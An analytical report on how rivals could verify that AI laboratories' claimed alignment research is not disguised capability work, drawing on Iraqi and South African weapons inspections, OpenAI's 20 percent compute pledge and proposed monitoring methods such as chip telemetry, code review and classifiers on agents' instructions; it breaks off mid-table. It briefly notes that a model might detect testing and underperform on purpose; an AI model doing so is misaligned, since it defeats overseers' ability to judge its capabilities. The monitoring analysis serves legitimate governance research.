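After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations ordered it to declare and destroy its chemical and biological weapons, its long-range missiles and its nuclear weapons programme. Iraq denied having any biological weapons. In September 1991, UN inspectors visited Al-Hakam, a plant deep in the desert with guard towers, underground cold stores and widely scattered buildings. Iraq said the plant made protein for animal feed.

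Kelly, who was on the team, was fairly sure the site was a germ weapons plant. Other inspectors saw the same buildings and drew different conclusions. A second team came in 1994 and found that Iraq's explanations for some of the equipment didn't match what the inspectors saw or calculated. UN officials in New York were still arguing about the site that autumn.

UN inspectors built their case against Iraq from many small inconsistencies. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced germs for weapons. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected the following month. Iraq then admitted that it had put germs into bombs and missile warheads, and handed over a large collection of documents. Richard Spertzel, the chief UN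 biological inspector, later said that inspectors who insisted on a single decisive find might never have forced the admission. Leitenberg adds that Iraq's repeated lies were an important part of the evidence.

Iraq secretly destroyed most of its remaining banned weapons in 1991, without inspectors present or adequate records, so when it later told the truth about this, it could not show how much it had destroyed. Kamel also told UN inspectors in 1995 that the weapons had been destroyed, but governments paid more attention to what he revealed about Iraq's past deception.

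The doubt seemed reasonable even to Kelly, who had been right about Al-Hakam. He wrote in 2002 that it was "remotely possible" that Iraq and Russia had both ended their programmes, and Iraq had in fact ended its own.

Inspectors returned in November 2002 after a four-year absence. They made hundreds of visits, some to places that Western intelligence services had suggested, and found no stockpiles. To a government that was already nearly certain, this was only moderate evidence. Suppose that it began 90 percent sure that Iraq had hidden weapons, and thought that inspectors would have a 70 percent chance of finding them. After a fruitless search, the probability that the weapons existed would be

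$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 1} \approx 0.73$$

Two more independent searches of the same quality would have reduced it to about 20 percent. The inspectors asked for more months to work, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

American officials also relied on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who said Iraq had germ laboratories on trucks. He later admitted he had made this up. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which the American government had set up to find the weapons, searched the country freely and questioned captured officials. In 2004 it reported that Iraq had had no stockpiles of banned weapons, apart from some chemical shells left over from before 1991.

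Saddam wanted the UN to lift its sanctions, which gave him a reason to prove that the weapons were gone. But he also wanted Iran to think that Iraq might still have them, and he feared that inspectors would spy for his enemies. As a result, his government acted as if it were hiding weapons, even though it was telling the truth when it said it had none.

### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa also lied about its weapons. When a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert in 1977, the government said that its nuclear programme was peaceful. South Africa then built six bombs. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, decided to scrap them, and engineers took them apart and melted down their highly enriched uranium. In July 1991 South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required it to declare all its nuclear material.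 De Klerk revealed only in March 1993 that the bombs had existed.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with the treaty, had to establish that South Africa had declared all of its enriched uranium. Its inspectors used years of operating records to calculate how much the enrichment plant should have produced, then compared the result with the declared stock. The numbers did not quite match at first, so the inspectors had to investigate the difference.

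After de Klerk's announcement, the IAEA added nuclear weapons experts to its inspection team. South Africa let the team visit former weapons sites, including undeclared ones, and talk to people who had worked on the bombs. The government had destroyed most of the design documents to stop anyone else from using them, but it had kept records of the uranium from each bomb. The inspectors also watched workers make the Kalahari test shafts unusable. The IAEA found no sign of missing bombs or a continuing weapons programme, but acknowledged that nobody could account for every gram of uranium the plant had produced.

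De Klerk's government also had a strong reason to want to be believed, because it hoped to end South Africa's isolation. But the country's other secret weapons programme, Project Coast, suggests that good intentions would not have been enough without the uranium and the records. Project Coast worked on chemical and biological weapons behind front companies, and its leaders described it as defensive. Much of what the public knows about it came from a criminal investigation and from Truth and Reconciliation Commission hearings in 1998. It had no equivalent of the uranium accounts to show whether every dangerous culture was gone.

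### What changed minds

The table compares the cases. It lists Iraq's false denial and its later true one separately because the government faced very different problems of proof in each.

| Case | Physical traces | Records | Access | Defectors and other insiders | Motive to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons | Anthrax leak, test chambers, large production lines | No full account | Some civilian sites, no military ones | Two senior defectors, both crucial | Strong: the programme broke a treaty |
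| American germ projects | Model bomb, small factory, test chambers | Missing from yearly declarations | No foreign inspection of the projects | Officials spoke to reporters | Hiding weaknesses from enemies |
| Missile defence | Tests, but no finished shield | Public aims and budgets | Little needed to know that it existed | Not important | Disputed: future use was the real question |
| Iraq's germ weapons, until 1995 | Al-Hakam, imported nutrients | False declarations, later many documents | Broad, but obstructed | Kamel's defection brought further admissions | Strong: Iraq wanted to keep the programme |
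| Iraq's missing weapons, until 2003 | None to find, apart from old shells | Poor records of destruction | Broad by late 2002 | Kamel accurate, Curveball false | Mixed: end sanctions, but keep Iran guessing |
| South Africa's nuclear bombs | Uranium that inspectors could measure | Detailed production and material records | Very broad after 1993 | Former staff gave interviews | Weak by 1993: it wanted to be believed |

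Records helped most when inspectors could check them against something physical. South Africa's accounts were convincing because inspectors could compare them with its stock of uranium, while Iraq had no weapons left to show and no good evidence that it had destroyed them. A government that plans to give up a programme should therefore bring in witnesses, or at least keep careful records, before it destroys anything.

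Insiders were very valuable in exposing the Soviet programme, but Curveball shows how much damage one false informant can do. Pasechnik and Alibek were more credible because their accounts matched satellite pictures, what Western visitors saw, and each other. Western experts saw a great deal in Russia but could not judge the military programme, because their hosts chose what to leave out. The visits still forced the hosts to give explanations, and a bad explanation about salt or animal feed gave the visitors something to check.

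These cases are a biased sample because they leave out programmes that are still hidden, and historians write less about disputes that ended quietly than about those that led to a scandal or a war. The cases can show how governments have caught deception or confirmed the truth, but not how often governments fail to do so.

### Why AI research would be harder to judge

AI research leaves fewer physical traces than any of these weapons programmes. Researchers can switch from alignment to capability work inside a data centre without releasing germs or needing a new building. The closest parallel is the vaccinia experiment at Koltsovo, where the same work could serve either defence or weapons development.

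Even in biology, a weapons programme eventually had to do something that a vaccine programme would not, such as filling bombs with germs. Capability research has no clear equivalent of such a step, because its product is a better model, which a sincere alignment programme may also need. A rival that waited for unmistakable evidence might therefore wait until after the capability gain had happened.

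AI results are also easy to copy. South Africa's inspectors could measure the uranium that came out of its bombs, and nobody could duplicate that uranium quickly. A laboratory that deleted a dangerous model could show inspectors an empty disk, but proving that no other copy existed would be much harder. A useful training method is even easier to hide, because a researcher can remember it. A laboratory that had honestly abandoned a line of capability research would therefore have trouble proving it, as Iraq did with its weapons programmes.

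Automation would also remove potential witnesses like Pasechnik, Alibek and the technical staff at Koltsovo. But agents can record every experiment as they run it, which is far more than Iraq recorded when it destroyed its weapons. Outsiders would still need a way to check those records.

Speed may be the greatest difference between weapons programmes and AI research. UN inspectors first saw Al-Hakam in September 1991, and Iraq did not admit to producing germs for weapons until almost four years later. Automated AI research can change a great deal in a few months, as OpenAI's did in 2026. Investigators who took as long as those in Iraq could reach the right answer about a research programme several generations of models too late.

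## How have the safety claims of AI laboratories and governments been received?

Outsiders have often doubted the AI laboratories' safety claims but have rarely been able to show whether the doubt was justified. No AI case is yet as well documented as the Soviet or Iraqi weapons programmes. The clearest is OpenAI's 2023 promise about chips, because the promise included a number and insiders later talked to a reporter.

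### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. Its job was to find ways of controlling an AI system smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff of about 25 to other work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people familiar with the team who said that it had never received anything close to 20 percent. The team got its chips from the ordinary company budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for more between revisions. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety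 had taken second place to "shiny products". A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike but did not address the missing chips. They thanked him and said that OpenAI would focus on testing the models it was developing rather than on theories about future ones, and that they wanted "harmony of safety and capabilities".

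OpenAI replied more directly that summer, telling US senators that it was still keeping its 20 percent compute commitment. Altman said the commitment covered safety efforts across the whole company. Critics objected that the 2023 announcement had introduced the new team and the compute in the same sentence, and that everyone had understood the compute to be for that team.

The two sides may have been counting different things. Safety efforts across a whole company could include filtering harmful answers, testing products before release and training on human preferences, all of which OpenAI needed to sell ChatGPT. If OpenAI counted this work, it could have reached 20 percent without giving the Superalignment team any more chips.

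### What an outsider would have needed to check it

Even the team could not tell whether OpenAI was on schedule. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20 percent a year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

Growth made the promise harder still to judge, because the 20 percent referred only to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that its total compute doubled every year, which is an invented rate. If the company set aside a fraction $p$ of the 2023 amount each year, the team's share of total compute in year $n$ would be

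$$\frac{p}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

If $p$ were 20 percent, the share could fall to 10 percent in the second year and 2.5 percent in the fourth without OpenAI breaking its promise. If $p$ were 5 percent, the share would fall to about 0.6 percent by the fourth year. A share of 1 or 2 percent in the first year would therefore break the promise on either of these readings. It would be consistent with the third reading, in which most of the compute arrives at the end, but OpenAI disbanded the team long before the four-year period was due to end in July 2027.

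To check the pledge, an outsider would have needed at least:

- the amount of compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and whether this included chips it had ordered but not yet received
- a schedule for each year
- a rule for deciding which projects counted
- the quarterly budgets, and records of what the allocated chips actually ran.

The announcement supplied none of these, and the team's publications would not have helped much either. In December 2023 the team released a paper on weak-to-strong supervision, which was a real contribution but contained no sign that the team was short of chips. According to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage held back more ambitious projects, which outsiders never saw.

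Staff were the main source of evidence, and OpenAI had made it risky for them to speak. Departing employees had to sign an agreement that let the company take back their vested shares if they criticised it or even admitted that the clause existed. Kahn's sources all spoke anonymously. Altman said he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company was changing its exit papers.

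Kahn's reporting does not suggest that the pledge was a cover from the start. OpenAI's leaders may have meant it, then preferred other projects when chips were scarce. This is closer to diversion than to cover, although the chips never reached the safety team. A rival state that had relied on the pledge would have been wrong whether or not the leaders had meant it.

### Alexander's case for keeping a lead

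OpenAI's pledge at least called for something different from ordinary capability research, whereas some safety strategies never do, or do so only after a long time. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) defends one such strategy, building on work by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a global pause in AI development, ideally lasting decades. Plan C is for a world in which governments fail to agree on a pause and the race continues:

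1. The companies that care most about alignment get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. Just before their AI becomes superintelligent, they agree among themselves to stop.
3. They "burn the lead" by spending the time they have gained on alignment research.
4. They release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned, at the last moment before a less careful company overtakes them.

The pause comes late because the companies want the most advanced AI they can still control to help with alignment. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but cannot think of a much better one if nobody can get a global pause in time.

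Scott Alexander argues against a position he calls SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He describes it as the view that safety-minded companies should stop even if their competitors continue, and that worried employees should resign. Alexander objects that this would hand the lead to whoever cared least about alignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, rejects much of Alexander's essay but accepts what he considers its best point, that a global pause is unlikely and that many of the good outcomes would have to come from Plan C.

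### Buterin's reply

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), comparing Plan C with an American technology entrepreneur's openly nationalistic call for the United States to win the race. He wrote that Alexander's version was much more thoughtful in tone, but that "functionally, the two plans amount to basically the exact same thing". In both, people who believe they are the good side build dangerous AI as fast as possible, so that they have time to do good with it before the bad side catches up.

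Buterin argued that Plan C abandons an ideal from one of Alexander's own earlier essays. That essay called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. By the same reasoning, racing doesn't show that a company is sincere, because getting ahead is at least as attractive to a company that wants only power.

A simple calculation shows how long the two plans would look the same. Suppose that the leading company is $T$ months from superintelligence and has a lead of $L$ months. Plan C and a plan simply to race call for the same conduct until the company reaches the threshold. They differ for at most the length of the lead, so the share of the whole period in which they match is at least

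$$\frac{T}{T+L}$$

If the threshold is 18 months away and the lead is six months, the plans match for 75 percent of the time. With a lead of two months, they match for 90 percent. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) thinks that Anthropic is already following such a strategy and will end up with a lead of less than one month. The plans would then match for about 95 percent of the time.

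Even in the last few weeks, it might be hard to tell a company burning its lead from one finishing a superintelligence as fast as it could, because both would run their most capable unreleased models on a great deal of compute, under tight security. CA23 also expects a company that is sincerely burning its lead to end up gambling on a "pivotal act", a single decisive step meant to remove the danger from other people's AI. A rival government might fear that almost as much as an ordinary bid for power.

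*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply at length. He wrote that he had repeatedly asked for a mutual pause, but that failed bargaining would not mean the better side should surrender. He would not tell Ukraine to stop fighting because war is evil, or ask a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

Pace offered a different comparison, in which Mexican drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government and a group of citizens plans to do so first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. The government would have good reason to arrest both groups. Unlike in Alexander's examples, where the danger depends mostly on who wins, the better group here is itself a danger. Which comparison fits depends partly on how likely a superintelligence built in a hurry is to escape control even if its developers are careful.

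Alexander makes the stronger case that the plans really differ. If a company stopped for six months and solved an important alignment problem, the result could be very different from that of a race without a pause. The intention to pause can have value even if outsiders cannot see it in advance. But Buterin is right about how the plan must look to China or a competing laboratory. By Bayes' rule, conduct that both plans require gives a rival no reason to change its mind about which plan the company is following.

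A sincere company could distinguish itself earlier by campaigning for a global pause or helping to develop ways of verifying one, though a company that wanted to look sincere might do the same. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) suggests a more demanding step, in which a leading company would stop its capability research first, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume only if its competitors failed to follow. The company would immediately risk part of its lead, which a company that only wanted to win would be reluctant to do. Irving would let the company define the pause itself to make the step easier, but outsiders would then have less to hold it to.

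### How China and the United States read each other

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, prompted the fullest public exchange between the United States and China about the motives behind safety claims. He called for slower progress and asked the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely. He warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, yet wrote that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation.

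The table lists what officials, state media and Chinese experts said that month about the essay and AI rivalry, as reported in Castillo and Chan (2026), *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, and Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

| Speaker | Public statement | Motive alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese foreign ministry | "Fearmongering" and "vicious competition" disrupt global AI governance; all sides should work together | None stated outright |
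| Chinese commerce ministry | The essay is further proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI" | Dominance |
| *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper | The essay seems to be about global security but is a "Cold War playbook" | Containment of China |
| Xiang Ligang, technology policy observer | Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to slow it down and widen the American lead | Containment of China |
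| Xiao Qian, Tsinghua University | Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models | Commercial advantage, by implication |
| President Donald Trump | The United States is ahead, and "whoever wins AI, wins" | None |
| Three US security agencies | Chinese developers made "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models | Taking American capabilities |

The Chinese accusation has a factual basis, since Amodei did propose restrictions on China and did want to preserve the American lead. But the proposed restrictions are poor evidence of whether his fear of AI was sincere or a pretext, because someone who feared both uncontrolled AI and Chinese power could have written the same essay as someone who cared only about Chinese power.

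Stan points out that the commerce ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as though it were White House policy. The ministry commented the day after Trump played down calls for his government to slow AI development. An argument from Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, may help explain why the ministry treated the essay this way. He told the *Global Times* that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people say that AI will decide national security and the future of civilisation. A foreign government that accepted his argument would have little reason to treat the company's opinions as private.

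Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said that the United States and China each want to prevent the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over them, and that China would naturally ask what safety cooperation could mean while the United States restricts its access to compute. Lee's interpretation is reasonable, but it is not a statement of Chinese policy.

The American statements that Castillo and Chan report are about China's power and behaviour, and none directly addresses whether China's interest in safety is sincere. The accusation about extracting American models might make an American official more suspicious, but it does not settle the question, because a government could let its companies copy foreign models and still fear losing control of AI. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, said the technique was common in the industry and accused the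 United States of wanting a monopoly.

China has also made safety claims. President Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for governing AI, and the head of the Ministry of State Security wants China to speed up building a system for managing AI security risks. Xi's proposal also presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI and seeks support from poorer countries. An American sceptic could therefore dismiss it as the *Global Times* dismissed Amodei's essay, as a safety proposal that benefits the country it came from.

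Translation adds to the difficulty because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. When a state security minister uses it about AI, an American reader may not know whether he is worried about uncontrollable AI, foreign spying or political dissent. Methods that keep a model from helping to build weapons can also keep it from criticising a government, so a programme honestly described as *anquan* research might be quite different from what the reader expects.

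### The complaint about the word "safety"

Some critics in the AI safety community think the word "safety" is now used to excuse almost anything. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, the pseudonymous writer rahulxyz (2026) recalls that the heads of the leading companies signed a statement about extinction risk in 2023, did almost nothing to slow down, and released even more capable models after the calls for pacing in 2026. Outsiders did not know what precautions the companies had taken, apart from a general assurance that humans were involved. rahulxyz concludes that people should ignore whatever the laboratories say about risk.

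That conclusion goes too far, because the record fits both a company that only pretends to worry and one that is worried but thinks, as Alexander does, that stopping alone would do no good. The complaint about unknown precautions is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on anybody's motives.

*What just happened?*, an essay on the history of the alignment community, partly blames alignment researchers. Many accepted arguments that the results could justify building powerful AI, but were "strategically committed to almost never calling out misuse of those arguments". They also rarely criticised the leading AI companies until recently. A company risks little by making a dubious safety claim if the people best able to recognise it stay silent.

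*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) defends the companies against cynics' cruder accusation that warnings about AI are meant to advertise the products, distract people from present harms or bring in regulations that would shut out smaller competitors. Alexander replies that company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Independent experts are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. About 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

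This is convincing evidence that the fear is genuine, but it is little help in judging how a particular company uses its chips. OpenAI warned that superintelligence might be catastrophic when it set up the Superalignment team, yet by Kahn's account the team still did not get enough computing power.

Accusations of bad faith can be as hard to check as the claims they attack. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a wave of posts in September 2026 that accused people who warn about AI of running a paid campaign, partly to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated did much to spread the accusation, but grants that many of the groups warning about AI are also well funded and deserve scepticism. An argument's funding is a reason to examine it more closely, but does not make the argument false.

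OpenAI's pledge was easier to check than most safety claims because it had a number, a starting date and a time limit. But it left enough undefined that the company could say it was keeping the promise while members of the team said it wasn't. Nobody could show that a company had broken a promise simply to take safety seriously, and the criticism OpenAI received for naming a figure gave other laboratories a reason to prefer such vague promises.

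## What can inspectors learn from compute, code and model behaviour?

Inspectors with good access to a data centre could establish fairly reliably how much compute it has. They would be less sure whether the chips were training models or running them, and even less sure what a particular experiment was. Finding out what the laboratory did with the results would be hardest. Chip records might have settled most of the dispute over OpenAI's 20 percent pledge, but a rival that fears cover, spillover or diversion would also need to know what the experiments were and how the laboratory used the results.

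The fullest list of methods is Scher's June 2026 catalogue of 28 ways governments could check compliance with a ban on some kinds of AI research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence. Eight of the methods are for finding secret projects, twelve for watching known laboratories, five for checking what declared chips do, and three for stopping dangerous AI systems and knowledge from spreading. Scher acknowledges that a few, such as having national leaders declare that breaking the ban is a serious offence, are not really verification. Most of the others could also help a rival examine a programme that claims to be safety research.

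### Counting chips and recognising training

Inspectors could begin visiting declared data centres almost at once, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). They would count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. The laboratory would keep a register of what each chip did, and inspectors would check that the declared work accounted for nearly all the available chip-hours. Electricity meters offer a rough cross-check, but power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Nobody has published figures on how often power monitoring raises false alarms.

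Suppose the government in the earlier example has a cluster of 100,000 chips, and inspectors can account for 98 percent of the chips' time. They could confirm that about 30 percent of the compute went to the teams the government calls alignment teams, but the equivalent of 2,000 chips would remain unexplained.

Training a model and running it produce different readings on a chip's sensors. A model answering a question passes data forward through its network once for each piece of the answer. Training also involves a backward pass through the network to adjust the model, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program that learned from labelled examples to separate training from other work, using nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a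 second. The program was 98.2 percent accurate on nine models of Nvidia chip, but only 43 to 87 percent accurate on the hardest disguised workloads. These results also assume that the chips' owner cannot falsify the readings, and preventing that would require secure hardware.

Even 98 percent accuracy can produce many false alarms if cheating is rare. In the basic test, the program caught 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. If 1 percent of the work on chips that supposedly serve users were really training, the share of correct flags would be

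$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.989}{0.01 \times 0.989 + 0.99 \times 0.0306} \approx 0.25$$

Three flags in four would be mistakes, so a flag would be a reason to look more closely rather than proof of cheating.

Automation also makes it less useful for inspectors to know that chips are only running models rather than training them. Using AI agents to plan experiments and write code involves running models, so a laboratory could do much of its research on chips that inspectors had correctly classified as not being used for training.

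### Half of the innovations needed eight chips or fewer

The 2,000 unexplained chips matter because many new ideas in AI began with very little hardware. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimates that about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed no more than eight H100s. Barnett worked out how much compute the original experiments used for each of 36 improvements to pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. The researchers who introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, used one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the computing power of a single H100.

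Each agent in the week-long runs of the 2026 safety study also had eight H100s. The unexplained 2 percent of the cluster could supply 250 such agents.

This finding has limits. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work needed to show that an idea holds up in larger models. The hardware used for a typical innovation has also roughly doubled each year, and would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028 if that trend continued. A hidden team could find plenty of promising ideas in small tests, but would still need large runs to learn which ones worked in a frontier model.

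But Barnett looked only at pre-training. Much alignment research concerns later stages, such as training on human preferences, which have generally used far less compute. A limit on unexplained chips tight enough to catch work on new pre-training methods could still miss work on these later stages.

### Reading plans, code and instructions

Inspectors have to look beyond the chips to learn what an experiment is. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one way to gather raw evidence of what a cluster has run. Someone would still have to judge whether the work complied with the rules, and the method does not cover undeclared chips.

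With pre-registration, a laboratory files a plan for each project before starting it, and reviewers look for anything the rules forbid. American drug companies do something similar for clinical trials. Researchers sincerely working on alignment could easily name the failure they wanted to reduce, the models they would train and the score they would use, and their later records would match the plan. The agents in the 2026 safety study wrote such plans, but one person would need 40 working weeks to review their 1,601 methods at an hour each, so software would have to do most of the reviewing.

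Scher expects pre-registration mainly to prevent accidental breaches. It would also make it harder for a laboratory that ran an unregistered experiment to claim that it had misunderstood the rules. But inspectors cannot tell from a plan where the results will lead, and even the researchers may be unable to predict this. Some plans, such as one to stop a model forgetting old skills, would also look much the same in a safety programme as in a capability programme.

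In automated code review, an AI system would screen a laboratory's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents, and tell inspectors only about possible breaches. The rival might learn that a rule had been broken without learning the training method involved. Scher's example of a breach is code for a new training algorithm. An honest alignment programme would constantly set off that warning, because inventing training methods is a large part of its work. If the reviewers exempted methods with a safety purpose, the AI would have to judge the purpose from the code, which again requires telling safety research from capability research.

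A clean report would also mean little unless the rival trusted the reviewer. The rival would need to know that the system was competent and had seen all the code, and that neither the laboratory nor the system had sabotaged the review. Publishing all the research would avoid the need for a confidential reviewer, but would reveal the methods.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led from Oxford, describe how two rivals might share such a reviewer:

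1. As the laboratory works, trusted hardware produces short strings from its code and data. These strings, called cryptographic commitments, do not reveal the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed them.
2. The laboratory later sends the code and data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both governments have inspected.
3. The data centre confirms that the material matches the strings.
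4. Review programs run there, including tests that the rival keeps secret, and only the results leave the building.

This would ease the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, that an inspection that reveals enough to catch cheating also reveals too much. But nobody has built such a data centre, and Harack and colleagues are not certain that anyone can make one secure enough.

Inspectors could also monitor what people ask a laboratory's AI agents to do. Scher proposes running classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, on the agents' instructions, tool use and answers. This may provide the most direct evidence of a laboratory's intentions, because automated researchers receive their aims in writing. If a government moved several thousand agents from alignment to capability research, inspectors would immediately see the change in their instructions. In a genuine alignment programme,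 most instructions would concern deception, jailbreaks and similar failures. Some would still be ambiguous, such as a request to make training cheaper or to find out why a model had failed a maths test.

AI companies already screen their models' conversations for misuse, and Scher thinks they could fairly easily screen for AI research too. Proving to a foreign inspector that the screening covered everything would be much harder. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, the method would give high confidence only if it covered nearly every cluster that could run capable research agents.

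### Following the results

Inspectors could also look for new methods in large training runs. Scher suggests that laboratories submit the code for every run above a certain size. Reviewers would check that each method in the code was already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. A secret team could still invent new methods, but its government could not use them on the largest clusters without risking discovery.

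In the earlier example, this check could measure spillover more directly than comparing benchmark scores. Reviewers could list the methods that came out of the alignment programme and see which appeared in the government's next frontier run. If none did, the rival would have good evidence that the programme had so far contributed little to capability. If some did, the result would be harder to interpret, because successful alignment methods are supposed to end up in frontier models. The run might include a new way to train for honesty, or a new way to train for maths that somebody had labelled as alignment. Reviewers could train the model with and without the method to see what it added, but doing this at full scale would be extremely expensive.

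Inspectors could also test finished models for unexplained gains in capability. This works best if an agreement has frozen both compute and research, because any large improvement would then be suspicious. It works less well if the government openly does capability research too. In the earlier example, a cover made capability research about 1.32 times as fast, while spillover from honest alignment research made it about 1.12 times as fast. Suppose the declared capability research alone would have raised a test score by 10 points, and that scores rise in proportion to research speed. The score would go up by 13.2 points if the alignment programme were a cover and 11.2 if it were honest. Inspectors would have to detect this two-point difference without knowing the 10-point baseline, because researchers still have no reliable way to predict how much capability a given amount of compute and research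 will produce.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not that it can do no more. This is a deeper problem with using tests to show that a programme is harmless. In one security test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of one type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and do badly on purpose. Extra training can sometimes bring out a hidden skill, but only if the testers have examples of that skill to train on.

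A surprisingly high score could therefore help expose a dishonest programme, but a low score could not prove that a programme is honest. Harack and colleagues describe this as a general problem in verification, since a state can prove it has an ability by using it but has no equally simple way to prove it lacks one. As a partial solution, they suggest accounting for as much compute as possible, because a chip-hour used for confirmed work cannot also have been used for something secret.

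### Asking the people involved

These checks work only on chips and models that inspectors know about. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence services would be the best way to find them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets governments demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but none has ever done so.

People can also tell inspectors things that records cannot show, such as why a laboratory began a project and what its managers plan to do next. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects with their help. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar scheme for AI, perhaps with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers, just as the Chemical Weapons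 Convention allows its inspectors to interview staff at chemical sites.

In a sincere programme, staff from different teams would describe the same aims, and their accounts would match the registered plans and the chip records. But honest staff may not know enough, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found. An alignment researcher might not know that another team was using the same method to build a stronger model. If nobody blows the whistle, there may be nothing to report, or people may be too frightened to speak up.

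Automation will probably make this evidence weaker. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Suppose that 287 people know about a deception and that each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.99^{287} \approx 0.94$$

If automation cut the number of people who knew to 20, the chance would fall to about 18 percent. Developers could partly make up for this by training the AI systems that do the research to refuse forbidden work and report it. A government could remove that training, but the people it needed to do so could become whistleblowers.

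### What would count as a breach?

These methods all check a laboratory's conduct against a rule, and Scher deliberately leaves open what the rule should be. If the rule banned all new training, chip readings might catch many breaches. Scher notes that most realistic rules would be harder to check this way.

A rule that allowed alignment research but not capability research would be especially difficult to apply. It would have to specify, for instance, whether agents could use self-distillation to make a model less sycophantic if this also improved the model's maths, and how large an improvement was acceptable. Inspectors could agree on every detail of the experiment and still disagree about whether it was legal, as American officials did about the CIA's model of a germ bomb.

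Even a clear rule might not address the danger that worried the rival. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that inspectors might prove that a model scored below some limit without showing that the limit was low enough to prevent harm. A rival could receive an accurate report that nobody had broken the rules and still fear spillover that the rules allowed. A treaty could restrict research regardless of its purpose, but negotiators would still have to decide which research to restrict.

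### How soon could the methods be ready?

The three main reports on verifying AI agreements, from Oxford, MIRI and the research organisation RAND, broadly agree that methods based on people could start soon and methods based on hardware need more work. Their estimates vary, partly because they assess different systems.

| Method | Harack and colleagues (Oxford) | *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (RAND) | Scher and Thiergart (MIRI) |
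|---|---|---|---|
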